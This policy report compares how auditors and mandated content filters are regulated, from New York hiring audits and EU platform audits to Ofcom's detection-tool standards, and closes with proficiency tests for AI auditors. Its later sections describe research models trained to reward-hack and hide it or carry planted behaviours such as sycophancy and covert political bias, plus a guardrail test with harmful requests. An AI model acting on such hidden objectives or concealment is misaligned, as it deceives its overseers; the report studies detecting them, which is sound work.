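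The New York City Council has taken up other AI legislation without amending the auditor rules. Its *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. A bill, Introduction 2602, would require third-party validation before anyone could market, sell or deploy an AI system in the city. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) objected for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this would amount to prior approval and would cover low-risk software. Tomkowitz also complained that several bills in the package rely on standards that do not exist yet. The Chamber wants less regulation in general, but the experience with hiring audits supports its complaint about missing standards.

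### Audits of large platforms in the EU

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audits check whether a platform applies its content moderation policies, which is the part the Ada Lovelace Institute describes, and also cover matters such as advertising, researchers' access to data, and the company's assessment of the risks it creates.

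The platform chooses its auditor, as in New York, but fewer auditors are eligible. The auditor must have proven expertise in risk management and adequate technical competence. It must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and it must promise not to do so for the next 12. The fee must not depend on the result, and no auditor may serve the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, which New York's auditors lack.

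Large accounting and consulting firms did much of the first round of work. Google and Meta hired EY, TikTok hired KPMG, and X hired FTI Consulting. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, chose a specialist, Holistic AI, which also produced about a fifth of New York's reports. EY already audited the accounts of both Google's parent company and Meta. The Act permits this because its ban on related services doesn't cover auditing, but a harsh opinion on content moderation could annoy a client that also pays EY for a financial audit.

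The auditor must give one of three opinions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. With either of the last two, the auditor must recommend changes, and the platform then has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't. Platforms therefore have a stronger reason to want a lenient auditor than employers do under New York's Local Law 144, which requires neither an opinion nor any changes.

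Auditors can reasonably disagree about similar facts because many of the duties depend on judgement. For instance, a platform must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has identified. If two platforms each remove most illegal posts within two days, one auditor could accept that as reasonable, while another could issue a negative opinion because the posts spread widely within hours. Requiring auditors to have expertise does not settle which of them is right, and a platform that learned which firm was more lenient could hire it next time.

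The European Commission's own investigations offer a partial check on the auditors. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over the design of its blue checkmark, its advertising archive and its obstacles to researchers. Two months earlier it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok also made it too hard for researchers to get data. Comparing these findings with the auditors' conclusions on the same duties would show whether the auditors missed problems that a public authority found. If the auditors agreed with the Commission, that would be weaker evidence of their skill, at least for X, because the Commission announced its preliminary findings in July 2024, before the first audit reports came out.

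### Whether this is a race to the bottom

The New York audits are often poor, but most of their defects have a plausible cause in the law or its enforcement as well as in competition among auditors:

| Defect | How a race could cause it | How it could arise without one |
|---|---|---|
| Few published audits | Not a likely effect | Employers decide whether the law covers them |
| Mostly favourable ratios | Auditors choose flattering data | Employers with bad ratios publish nothing |
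| Narrow measurements | Auditors sell only the legal minimum | The rule asks for little more than ratios |
| Weak test data | Cheap auditors avoid the work of collecting real data | Clients withhold data, or the tool is new |
| Wrong comparison groups | Auditors pick the group that helps the client | The rule is hard to apply to tiny groups |

Weak enforcement probably matters most. If the city finds almost none of the violations, an employer that wants to save money can skip the audit altogether instead of hiring a cheap auditor. Employers who do pay for an audit may be unusually careful or may want to reassure customers. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practising auditors who had published reports under the law, argued that calculations alone can't capture discrimination and developed criteria that go beyond them. Some auditors were therefore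 offering more than the law required, although the paper does not report how many clients wanted it.

There is little evidence on auditor shopping. The researchers found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, and almost all of the follow-ups came from the same auditor as before. Clients were evidently not switching auditors every year to get a better result. But clients who had found a lenient auditor the first time would also stay, and the other 12 reports may include some from employers who left their auditor after an unwelcome report and never published another.

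Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors. Holistic AI and DCI each produced 20 per cent of the reports and BABL AI produced 16 per cent, so three firms accounted for more than half. Eleven firms are enough for competition. Researchers found that New York's car inspection stations gave more favourable results as new stations entered the market, but nobody has shown the same pattern among these auditors.

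Local Law 144 may also give clients less reason to seek leniency than the Gujarat pollution audits did. A factory with a very bad reading risked closure, whereas an employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 can legally keep using it. The pressure for leniency comes from outside Local Law 144, because clients fear lawsuits and want to advertise their tools as fair. It should be strongest among vendors, which use one audit to sell to many employers.

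Price competition among auditors is somewhat easier to believe, though the only evidence comes from a seller. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) say their firm, Eticas.ai, built software for these audits that costs a fraction of what manual auditing does. They call it a "lite" version of their main product, which also examines the steps before and after the hiring tool's decision.

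Cheaper audits are to be expected where a law specifies a few calculations and sets no other standard. They need not be worse by the law's own measure, since a computer can divide one selection rate by another as well as a consultant can. They leave out work that the law never required. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino themselves criticise this legal minimum. They noticed population figures in published audits that suggested the data did not come from New York, and they want the law to require recent local data.

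They also worry that auditors have to trust whatever data the client provides. They propose that regulators re-examine a small random share of audited systems in depth, running each system alongside its developers and auditors. This resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat, and it would catch employers that had supplied flattering data as well as auditors that had not looked closely.

Nobody publishes what a Local Law 144 audit costs, how many hours it takes, or whether the employer or the vendor paid for it. There is also no record of auditors a client considered and rejected, audits it commissioned but never posted, or draft results that changed before publication. Reports under the Digital Services Act at least name the auditor and include a declaration of interests, so outsiders can see when a platform changes firms, but they need not disclose the fee. Gerchick and colleagues recommend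 that employers submit every audit to a public collection and keep old versions online. If employers also had to report the fee, who paid it, and who the previous auditor was, researchers could see within a few years whether clients with low ratios were more likely to change auditors and whether cheaper audits contained more errors.

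## Mandated content filters with and without accuracy standards

A content filter is easier to test than an auditor, because a tester can run the same items through two products and count each one's errors. A legislature could therefore set a performance standard more easily for filters than for audits, but laws that require filters differ widely on accuracy. An American law from 2000 sets no level of accuracy, and British rules on age checks give criteria without numbers. Britain's new standards for tools that detect terrorism and child abuse material set pass marks for the evidence a developer submits, while a Chinese standard for chatbots limits the errors themselves.

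### A filter requirement with no accuracy standard

The Children's Internet Protection Act, which Congress passed in December 2000, covers schools and libraries that receive federal discounts on internet access. To keep the discounts, they must certify that they have a filter against obscene images and child pornography and, when minors use the computers, against images harmful to minors. The discounts do not pay for the filter, so schools had a reason to look for a cheap one.

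The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wrote the detailed rules. Some organisations asked it to make schools certify that their filters were effective. In paragraph 33 of its *Report and Order* (2001), the FCC refused because the act did not require such a certification and an effectiveness standard would conflict with the FCC's goal of "minimizing the burden" on schools and libraries. It also declined to require them to publish the filter vendor's name or count how often the filter failed or blocked legitimate material.

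Most commenters on the rules doubted that any product could block everything the act covered, and they feared that schools would face charges of making false statements. The FCC replied that Congress presumably did not mean to penalise anyone who acted reasonably and in good faith. That was fair to schools, which could not measure a filter's errors. The act told another agency to evaluate filters, but it did not report until August 2003, almost two years after the first schools had to certify.

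### What tests of the early filters found

Libraries and civil liberties groups challenged the act, and a federal court in Pennsylvania heard detailed evidence on filters in 2002. Benjamin Edelman, an expert witness for the challengers, had tested four leading filters on more than 500,000 web addresses, chosen mainly from subjects unrelated to sex, such as government. Edelman found 6,777 addresses that at least one filter blocked, including the sites of an orphanage in Honduras and a cancer treatment centre in Louisiana, and a page about bad breath that all four blocked.

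A team of reviewers, mostly current or former students of library science, then examined 699 of the blocked sites and judged 68 per cent of them suitable for a public library. If that share held for the whole list, the four filters together had wrongly blocked about 4,600 addresses, or 0.9 per cent of those Edelman tried. The government's expert studied sites that filters had blocked in libraries and found that 6 to 15 per cent did not fit even the filter's own categories. The court treated those figures as minimum estimates.

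Edelman's result is a rough false positive rate, while the government's is the share of blocks that were mistakes, so a vendor and a critic could truthfully cite different figures. Neither result measures recall, the share of pornography that the filters caught. The court found that filters also missed a substantial amount of pornography, but it did not trust the only estimate it had of how much.

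The court attributed many of the errors to shortcuts by filtering companies, which had too few staff to review every page on the web. The companies sometimes blocked a whole site because of one section, and they seldom rechecked pages they had already classified. The court struck down the rules for libraries in May 2002. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2003, partly because an adult can ask a librarian to switch the filter off.

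A study in the medical journal *JAMA* measured both kinds of error. In *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* (2002), Richardson, Resnick and colleagues imitated teenagers' searches and tested seven products on 2,467 health sites and 516 pornographic ones. The average results depended heavily on how strictly the researchers set the filters:

| Setting | Pornographic sites blocked | Health sites blocked |
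|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 87% | 1.4% |
| Moderate | 90% | 5% |
| Most restrictive | 91% | 24% |

Moving from the loosest setting to the strictest raised the share of pornography blocked by four percentage points, but the filters also blocked about 17 times as many health sites. The choice of product mattered much less. At the loosest setting, the seven products blocked 84 to 90 per cent of the pornography and 0.6 to 2.3 per cent of the health sites.

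Congress had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, to evaluate filters. NTIA's *Study of Technology Protection Measures in Section 1703* (2003) relied on 42 public comments instead of new tests. Some of the comments cited 26 laboratory tests from 1995 to 2001, of which 19 found filters effective, four had mixed results and three found them ineffective. The list came from N2H2, which sold one of the four filters in the court case, so it may have left out unfavourable tests. The ten laboratories also had no common definition of "effective".

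NTIA concluded that existing products could meet most, if not all, of schools' needs. It made two recommendations, one about training and the other about the wording of the act, but neither would have set a minimum accuracy.

### Whether schools bought on price

There is no good evidence on whether schools chose the cheapest filters or whether cheaper filters were worse. Respondents told NTIA that schools had to weigh economic factors along with technical and educational ones, and the district court described filters as relatively cheap, but neither statement answers these questions. The FCC had declined to collect the vendor names and error counts that researchers would need to find out.

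The *JAMA* results make a severe race to the bottom less likely, at least among the better-known products of 2002. A school that chose the cheapest of the seven would have got roughly the same accuracy as one that chose the most expensive. A school could do far more damage by picking the strictest setting, perhaps to avoid complaints from parents. Teachers and pupils could also see many of the mistakes, such as a blocked page on allergies. In a Pew study that NTIA cited, most students felt that filters blocked important information.

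### British rules with criteria but no numbers

An age check is also a classifier, since it sorts users into adults and children. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, sites that carry pornography must use age checks that are "highly effective" at determining whether a user is a child. In January 2025 Ofcom, the communications regulator, issued guidance with four criteria (technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness) but set no numerical minimum for any of them. Ofcom accepts methods such as matching a face to a photo ID, estimating age from a face, and credit card checks, but not a box that users tick to declare they are over 18.

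This excludes the cheapest and worst option, which the American act would have allowed if it had covered age checks, but it leaves a lot of room among the remaining methods. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) fined one pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks, plus £30,000 for ignoring a request for information. An official can confirm that a site has no check by visiting it. Later that month, Ofcom (2026) began investigating whether Aylo, which runs Pornhub, had met its duty to keep children away from pornography. If that case depends on how well an existing check works, Ofcom will have to decide how many children a "highly effective" check may let through.

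Tests of facial age estimation software show why accuracy standards matter. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation: Age Estimation and Verification* (2024), a report by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American standards agency, compared six products on about 11.5 million photographs from government records. On visa photos, the best product was off by 3.1 years on average, compared with 4.3 years for the best product in 2014. Five of the six beat the 2014 figure, but one company was selling software no more accurate than the best product of a decade earlier. Accuracy also varied with the person's sex, age and region of birth and with image quality.

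Sites allow for such errors by setting the age threshold above 18. Suppose a site admits anyone whose estimated age is at least 25 and asks everyone else for identification. If errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, software with an average error of 3.1 years would admit about 2 per cent of 17-year-olds, and software with an average error of 4.3 years would admit about 7 per cent. These percentages are only illustrative, because real errors are less regular. With the same software, the site could also lower the threshold enough to halve the inconvenience to young adults, but it would then admit many more children.

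Ofcom took a similar approach to software that scans users' posts. In June 2025 it proposed that certain large platforms should find out whether sufficiently accurate, effective and unbiased tools existed for detecting fraud, child abuse images, grooming and encouragement of suicide, and use them if they did. Smith (2025), in *Ofcom's proactive technology measures*, objected that Ofcom had described how to choose and adjust the tools but had set no concrete limits on how they should operate. Two platforms could follow the same process and end up with very different rates of wrongful removal.

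People who want accuracy standards usually worry about the harm that filters miss, but Smith's concern was freedom of expression. Human rights law requires restrictions on speech to be predictable, and users cannot predict what a platform will remove if the rules don't limit its errors. A numerical limit would answer only part of this objection. For many offences, Smith argued, guilt or innocence depends on information the software never has. In November, Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced stricter rules on one of these categories of offence.

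### Britain's minimum standards of accuracy

Ofcom also has a stronger power, the "Technology Notice", which orders a particular platform to use a particular kind of tool against terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse. The tool must first be accredited against minimum standards that the government sets. The government published these as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September, following Ofcom's advice of 8 May.

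The draft standards in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) set pass marks for an audit of documents, but no minimum recall or maximum false positive rate. The developer answers questions about its tool and submits evidence. An assessor, either Ofcom or a body it appoints, gives each answer 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, 1 point if it has notable limitations, and 0 if it is missing or appears misleading. The points are converted to a score out of 100.

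The questions belong to 16 objectives under four principles, which are technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. If the weaker answers all earn 1 point, the pass marks translate as follows:

| What the assessor scores | Pass mark | Share of answers that need robust evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The objective on performance metrics | 80 | 75% |
| Each of the other 15 objectives | 40 | 25% |
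| Each of the four principles | 60 | 50% |

A tool must also score at least 60 overall to pass, but this requirement makes no difference. The overall score is a weighted average of the four principle scores, so a tool that gets at least 60 on each can't average less than 60.

The objective on performance metrics comes closest to a performance standard. The developer must have tested the tool thoroughly, must report its false positive rate along with "other appropriate performance metrics", and must show that the tool can detect the relevant material. But the developer runs the tests on data it chose and largely decides which other metrics are appropriate. A tool that finds 60 per cent of abuse images could earn full marks if its documentation is excellent, while one that finds 95 per cent could fail because its developer kept poor records. An assessor might mark down a tool with very weak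 results as unsuitable for use, but the draft does not define a weak result.

The audit is still more useful than a certificate that a filter exists. A developer that has never measured its false positives can't pass, and one whose test data represent the harm poorly will lose points. These requirements make it harder to sell a tool whose accuracy is unknown, but they do much less to exclude one that is known to be inaccurate.

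### Why Ofcom decided against independent tests

In December 2024, Ofcom's *Technology Notices consultation* described a possible second stage, in which an independent tester would run every tool that passed the audit. Ofcom listed recall among the measures for which it might calculate thresholds. By May 2026, it had dropped the second stage, at least for now. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) summarised the reasons as legal, technical and cost-related.

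The legal difficulty is specific to this field because possessing images of child abuse is a crime, and few organisations may hold them even for testing. A testing body would need formal agreements with those organisations and a highly secure computer system, probably on its own premises.

Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), which the consultancy PUBLIC carried out, estimated the costs:

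| | Audit only | Audit and independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | £233,000 to £1.8 million | £1.2 million to £9.3 million |
| Each year of operation | £146,000 to £628,000 | £340,000 to £1.1 million |

The ranges are wide because they depend on how the scheme would work. The evidence behind them was also thin, consisting of 24 interviews and seven survey responses. PUBLIC expected 40 to 80 applicants in each round. Divided among them, the extra cost of setting up the tests would be between £12,000 and £190,000 per applicant. Having to pay that could deter a small developer, but it is a modest sum for a government that may order large platforms to scan private messages.

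Ofcom also worried that nobody would apply for accreditation, which is voluntary. If no tool passes, Ofcom can't order a platform to use one. In its impact assessment, Ofcom said it had tried to set the standards no higher than necessary, partly by leaving out independent tests. It added that if no tool could pass even these standards, probably none was accurate enough. The EU faced the same pressure with notified bodies, where a shortage of qualified checkers became a reason to relax or postpone the requirements.

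Several respondents wanted common test data. Britain's National Crime Agency thought using the same data for every tool could build trust, and Videntifier, which sells detection software, suggested a standard test database. Ofcom answered that if developers ran such tests themselves, there would be "no straightforward way to know" whether they had done so honestly. That is a good reason not to rely on developers' tests. But the audit also relies on them, and gives developers more freedom than a common database would, so Ofcom's argument supports the opposite conclusion. Having an independent tester run the tests would remove the problem.

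Before issuing a notice, Ofcom will decide case by case whether to commission an independent test of the tool's compatibility with the platform. Such a test could be more informative than a laboratory trial because it would use the platform's real mix of content. If several accredited tools would suit a platform, Ofcom expects to let the platform choose among them where appropriate. The platform could then choose the cheapest, and without published error rates it would be hard for anyone to tell how that tool's accuracy compared with the others'.

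Ofcom knew of no other regulator that had tried to accredit this kind of software. One respondent pointed it to the American agency's face tests, which report each company's results on the same photographs but set no pass mark.

### China's numerical limits

China regulates what chatbots may say, and its rules contain the kind of numbers that Ofcom avoided. TC260-003, a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, tells companies how to assess a generative AI service before offering it to the public. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, adopted this approach and took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies must register public chatbots with the authorities and need a safety assessment to register.

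TC260-003 requires three tests of the model's answers:

| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The limits apply to the whole service, though a company can use a filter to meet them. The last two resemble a minimum recall and a maximum false positive rate. A company that refused everything would fail the third test.

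The numbers are less strict than they look. A sample of 300 questions leaves a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. A model with a true refusal rate of 93 per cent on the forbidden questions would pass by luck about one time in ten, and more often if its developer could draw new samples until it passed. The company also writes the question bank and may carry out the assessment itself. It can use another classifier to judge the answers, and China's TC260-003 sets no accuracy standard for that classifier, although it sets a performance standard for the chatbot.

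A precise target is not necessarily a good one. The 31 risks that the tests must cover include discrimination and breaches of privacy, but the list begins with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overturn the political system, so a chatbot with a high score may be an effective censor.

### How far commercial AI safety classifiers differ

Companies that build on AI models can buy filters that screen users' requests and the models' replies. If a law required such a filter without a standard, the buyer's choice would matter a good deal more than it did for American schools in 2002. In June 2025, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks published *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, a comparison of the built-in filters on three large AI platforms. They sent each one 1,000 harmless requests and 123 requests designed to obtain harmful material:

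| Platform | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 91% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 92% | 13.1% |

All three would satisfy a rule to "use a filter". Platform 1 let through about five times as many harmful requests as platform 2. Platform 3 blocked about 20 times as many harmless requests as platform 2 and almost no more harmful ones. Palo Alto Networks sells AI security products, so it benefits when the built-in filters look inadequate. The sample of 123 requests is small, but the gap between 53 and 91 per cent is much too large to be due to chance. The vendors have probably changed their filters since.

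*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial services that detect hate speech, using five million queries. OpenAI's and Amazon's did slightly better than the others, but all five missed hatred in coded language and flagged harmless posts about minorities, partly because they reacted to words such as "black". A performance standard with separate scores for both kinds of post would have exposed these errors, which customers could not have avoided by buying the most expensive service.

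Neither comparison included prices, so they don't show whether the worse filters were cheaper. But in both, a buyer who wanted a cheap or undemanding filter could find large differences in quality.

### Arguments against fixed thresholds

Technology can quickly make a legal minimum obsolete. If a legislature in 2014 had required age estimation software to have an average error of no more than 4.3 years, only the best product on the market would have qualified. By 2024 almost every product in the American tests could have met that limit, and vendors would have had no legal reason to do better. This is a strong argument against writing a number into a statute, but a regulator could revise the figure after each round of tests. Even an outdated minimum excludes products that fall below it, and it becomes harmful mainly if buyers treat a pass as proof of high quality.

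A score also depends on the test. In the earlier example, where one message in a thousand was harmful, only about 9 per cent of classifier A's flags were correct. If half the messages in a test were harmful, 99 per cent of its flags would be correct. A regulator that set a minimum percentage of correct flags would therefore have to specify the proportion of harmful messages in the test, as the National Crime Agency asked Ofcom to do. Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on that proportion, but they do depend on how difficult the test items are, and a company that writes its own questions, as in China, can make them easy.

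Publishing test items also makes them less reliable for later tests. After Edelman put his list of wrongly blocked sites online, the maker of one filter, Cyber Patrol, unblocked most of them. That helped the sites' owners, but anyone who retested the filter with the same list would have greatly overestimated its accuracy. Testers therefore have to keep some items secret and replace them regularly, as in laboratory proficiency testing. This adds to the cost and is especially difficult with child abuse images, because testers can't commission new ones.

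The most serious objection to a minimum blocking rate is that it can encourage over-blocking. If American law had required filters to block 90 per cent of pornography, the average product in the *JAMA* study would have needed its moderate setting instead of its loosest, and the share of health sites blocked would have risen from 1.4 to 5 per cent. A minimum of 91 per cent would have raised that share to 24 per cent. Regulators can prevent this by also limiting false positives, as China does.

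Even two limits can miss errors that mainly affect one group. At the loosest setting, filters blocked 1.4 per cent of health sites overall, well within a 5 per cent limit. But they blocked about 10 per cent of the health sites that came up in searches for terms such as "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay". A teenager looking for that information would have met wrongful blocks at about seven times the overall rate, so a regulator would need to set limits for particular subjects as well as for the total.

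## Certifying checkers by how they perform on known cases

A regulator can measure how much a checker misses by giving it cases whose answers the regulator already knows. Medical laboratories call this a proficiency test. A testing body sends out a blood sample with a known potassium level, the laboratory reports its measurement, and the body compares the two figures. If a checker needs a good score to get or keep its licence, the test is a performance standard. Britain's accreditation scheme for content filters scores evidence that the developer supplies, so it is not a full test of this kind.

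### How the test works

The tester first builds the cases, using both sound and faulty items so that it can also count false alarms. The faults should resemble those that occur in practice, and some should be hard to find. To test a drug-testing laboratory, the tester can add a measured amount of cocaine to clean urine. To plant a fault in an AI model, the tester has to train the model to misbehave and then confirm that the training worked.

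As with tests of content filters, the tester must then keep the cases secret and replace any that leak, so it needs more cases than it uses in one round.

It can also disguise the cases as ordinary work by sending them through a real client. This measures how a checker works on a normal day rather than the best it can do when it knows it is being tested. A disguised test can also catch auditors who hide faults to please clients. They have no reason to hide faults in an announced test, but may well do so when the planted fault seems to belong to a paying customer.

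The tester then sets a pass mark, which should limit both missed faults and false alarms. The tester may also weight some errors more heavily, for example by failing any checker who misses a fault that could kill people.

Finally, the tester has to repeat the test, because staff and methods change. But repeat attempts give weak checkers more chances to pass by luck. Suppose the pass mark is 8 out of 20 planted faults and an auditor typically finds 30 per cent of faults. They have a 23 per cent chance of passing on one attempt, but a 54 per cent chance of passing at least once in three. The tester can limit the number of attempts or add up the scores.

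### Pap smears and the 1988 law

In 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported that high-volume American laboratories were misreading Pap smears, the slides of cells that doctors use to screen for cervical cancer. Some laboratories paid technicians by the slide and gave them far more slides than they could read carefully. A woman whose smear came back clear could not tell whether the technician had read it carefully. Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, which brought nearly all laboratories that test human samples under federal rules.

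A technician may now read no more than 100 slides a day, which limits how far a laboratory can cut costs by hurrying. Laboratories must also take proficiency tests. For most substances covered, a laboratory receives five samples three times a year and has to get at least four right. If it fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, it can lose the right to test for that substance.

The law also called for individual tests of the people who read Pap smears, under normal working conditions where practicable. Nationwide testing began only in 2005, 17 years after the law passed. Each reader has two hours to examine ten slides and needs 90 points out of 100 to pass. About 9 per cent failed their first attempt in 2005 and about 5 per cent in 2006. Readers may have improved, but they may also have got used to the format, and some weak readers may have stopped reading smears. The failure rates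 do not measure how often readers miss cancers, and there is no comparable national figure from before 1988.

Ten slides are also too few to measure skill well. If the rule were nine correct out of ten, a reader who classifies 90 per cent of slides correctly would fail about one time in four, and one who gets 80 per cent right would pass more than one time in three. The actual scoring penalises a missed cancer more heavily, which makes the test better at catching dangerous readers, but results still depend partly on luck.

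The evidence for other laboratory tests is mixed too. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded from proficiency scores that quality at hospital laboratories might not have improved in recent years. The scores at least made it possible to check whether quality had improved, which nobody could do for the EU's notified bodies.

### Disguised samples in drug testing

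The best evidence for disguising the cases comes from laboratories that test urine for drugs. In 1985 Hansen, Caudill and Boone of the Centers for Disease Control reported in the medical journal *JAMA* on 13 laboratories that served 262 methadone clinics. The clinics submitted prepared samples as if they came from patients. Error rates varied enormously between laboratories:

| Drug | Samples with the drug that laboratories reported as clean | Samples without the drug that laboratories reported as positive |
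|---|---|---|
| Amphetamines | 19% to 100% | 0% to 37% |
| Cocaine | 0% to 100% | 0% to 6% |
| Methadone | 0% to 33% | 0% to 66% |
| Morphine | 5% to 100% | 0% to 10% |

At least one laboratory missed cocaine in every sample that contained it. Hansen and colleagues concluded that laboratories took greater care with samples they knew to be tests than with routine samples.

Laboratories that test federal workers for drugs came under stricter rules in 1988. To be certified, a laboratory must identify at least 90 per cent of the drugs in several rounds of samples that it knows are tests. It must also report no false positives, since one could lead to someone losing their job. Federal agencies must also send disguised test samples along with their employees' samples. Under recent versions of the guidelines, these make up at least 3 per cent of the samples an agency sends, up to 400 a year, and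 about three-quarters of them contain no drugs.

It is hard to say how much the disguised samples themselves reduced errors, because certified laboratories must also confirm every positive result with a second, more exact chemical method, which would prevent many false positives on its own. The methadone clinics' laboratories also did different work, so their results are not a proper baseline for federal testing. Disguised samples become harder to justify once errors are rare. In 2018, the Department of Transportation, which oversees drug tests for transport workers, stopped requiring employers to send them.

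Rules against giving test cases special treatment are a weaker safeguard than disguising the cases. Medical laboratories must handle proficiency samples the same way as patients' samples and sign a statement that they did. But in 2015 the Wall Street Journal, citing former employees, reported that the blood-testing company Theranos had run some proficiency samples on both its own devices and other companies' machines. When the results differed, managers reportedly told staff to submit only the other machines' results, although Theranos used its own devices for some patients. An AI evaluator could similarly assign its best researchers to a licensing test and junior staff to clients.

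### Auditing models with planted faults

Researchers have already tested AI auditors by giving them faults to find. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams that did not know the hidden objective investigated the model, and three of them found it. The fourth could only converse with the model, while the others also had access to its internal workings and training data. Four teams are too few to show much, but the result suggests that a certificate should specify what access the auditor had when it passed.

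Four teams and one fault are far too few for a licensing test, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains a larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some models flatter every user, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to confess.

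The auditor was an AI agent that questioned each model and listed ten guesses about the planted behaviour. Another AI model judged whether any of the guesses described it. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. A tool meant to make the audited model more honest lowered it to 22.3 per cent, partly because models reported faults they did not have and the agent pursued these.

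The method of planting the fault mattered as much as the agent's tools. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. The best tool reached 86.6 per cent on the easiest type, but no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest. If a regulator set the pass mark at 80 per cent, the same auditor could pass or fail depending on how the tester had trained the models. Nobody yet knows which method produces faults most like those that would arise naturally in future models. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training leaves traces inside the model.

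AuditBench would need several changes before a regulator could use it for licensing. Its models are public, so a licensing body would have to train its own and keep them secret. The scoring does not penalise wrong guesses, so it measures recall but not false positives. Adding sound models would help measure them, but no model is perfectly sound. The base model already had quirks, so an auditor who reports one has not necessarily made a mistake.

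Disguising the test is probably the hardest step to transfer to AI evaluation. A drug-testing laboratory handles thousands of similar samples, so nobody notices a few extra, but a frontier AI evaluator may have five clients and spend weeks on each. The regulator would need a developer to hand over a doctored copy of its model as if it were the real one, and the developer could warn an auditor it wanted to keep. The regulator might reduce this risk by secretly choosing which of several copies to doctor, but the developer would probably still know that a test was under way.

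Planting faults in documents would be easier. An Illinois auditor will compare a developer's conduct with its published framework. A tester could prepare a realistic file in which the developer promises ten safety tests in its framework but the logs contain only nine, or in which a report gives a better score than the raw results support. This would require no new science and would catch an auditor who signs without reading, but it would not measure whether the auditor can find a dangerous ability in a model.

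### How far chance can separate two auditors

Suppose two auditors are equally good and each has a 50 per cent chance of finding any given fault. With 20 planted faults, each will find ten on average, but their scores will usually differ. The spread of the difference between them, measured as a standard deviation, is

√(2 × 20 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 3.2 faults

By chance alone, they will therefore be at least this far apart:

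| Gap between two equally good auditors | How often it occurs by chance |
|---|---|
| 5 faults or more | 15% |
| 6 faults or more | 8% |
| 7 faults or more | 4% |

Chance alone would produce a gap as large as 13 to 7 between the two auditors' scores about one time in 12, even though it looks like a large difference in quality. Chance can also hide a real difference. If one auditor finds 80 per cent of faults and the other 60 per cent, the worse auditor will score at least as well roughly one time in ten. A tester would need nearly 200 faults to keep chance differences usually within ten percentage points.

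This calculation assumes that all the faults are equally hard to find and that finding one doesn't change the chance of finding another. If some faults are so easy that every auditor finds them and others so hard that none does, two equally good auditors will get closer scores. But only the faults of middling difficulty will then distinguish good auditors from bad, which makes the test effectively shorter. AuditBench's results partly fit this pattern. The agent with ordinary chat found the animal welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs, but noticed one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16.

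Automated auditors are easier to test because a tester can erase their memory and run them again. AuditBench used 896 runs for each set of tools, enough to reduce the effect of chance to a few percentage points. But repetition cannot make up for a narrow choice of faults, and those runs covered only 14 behaviours.

Gupta (2025), in *Regulatory Policies on Ethics Evaluations for Large-Scale AI Systems*, criticises the weak statistics in legally required audits, such as New York's hiring audits. Gupta wants to explore making an audit's statistical reliability a factor in the regulator's decision. For licensing auditors, this could mean refusing a licence only when an auditor's score on known cases is too low to be explained by chance.

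### Whether the science is too immature

A licensing test needs agreement on what counts as a fault and on how to measure it. Critics can reasonably argue that AI evaluation has neither. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method) from leading research conferences. Only 16.0 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4 per cent offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Most papers defined what they measured, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. The review covered every kind of ability, and only 8.1 per cent of the benchmarks concerned alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. But the paper singled out alignment as a field where definitions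 such as "harmlessness" are often disputed.

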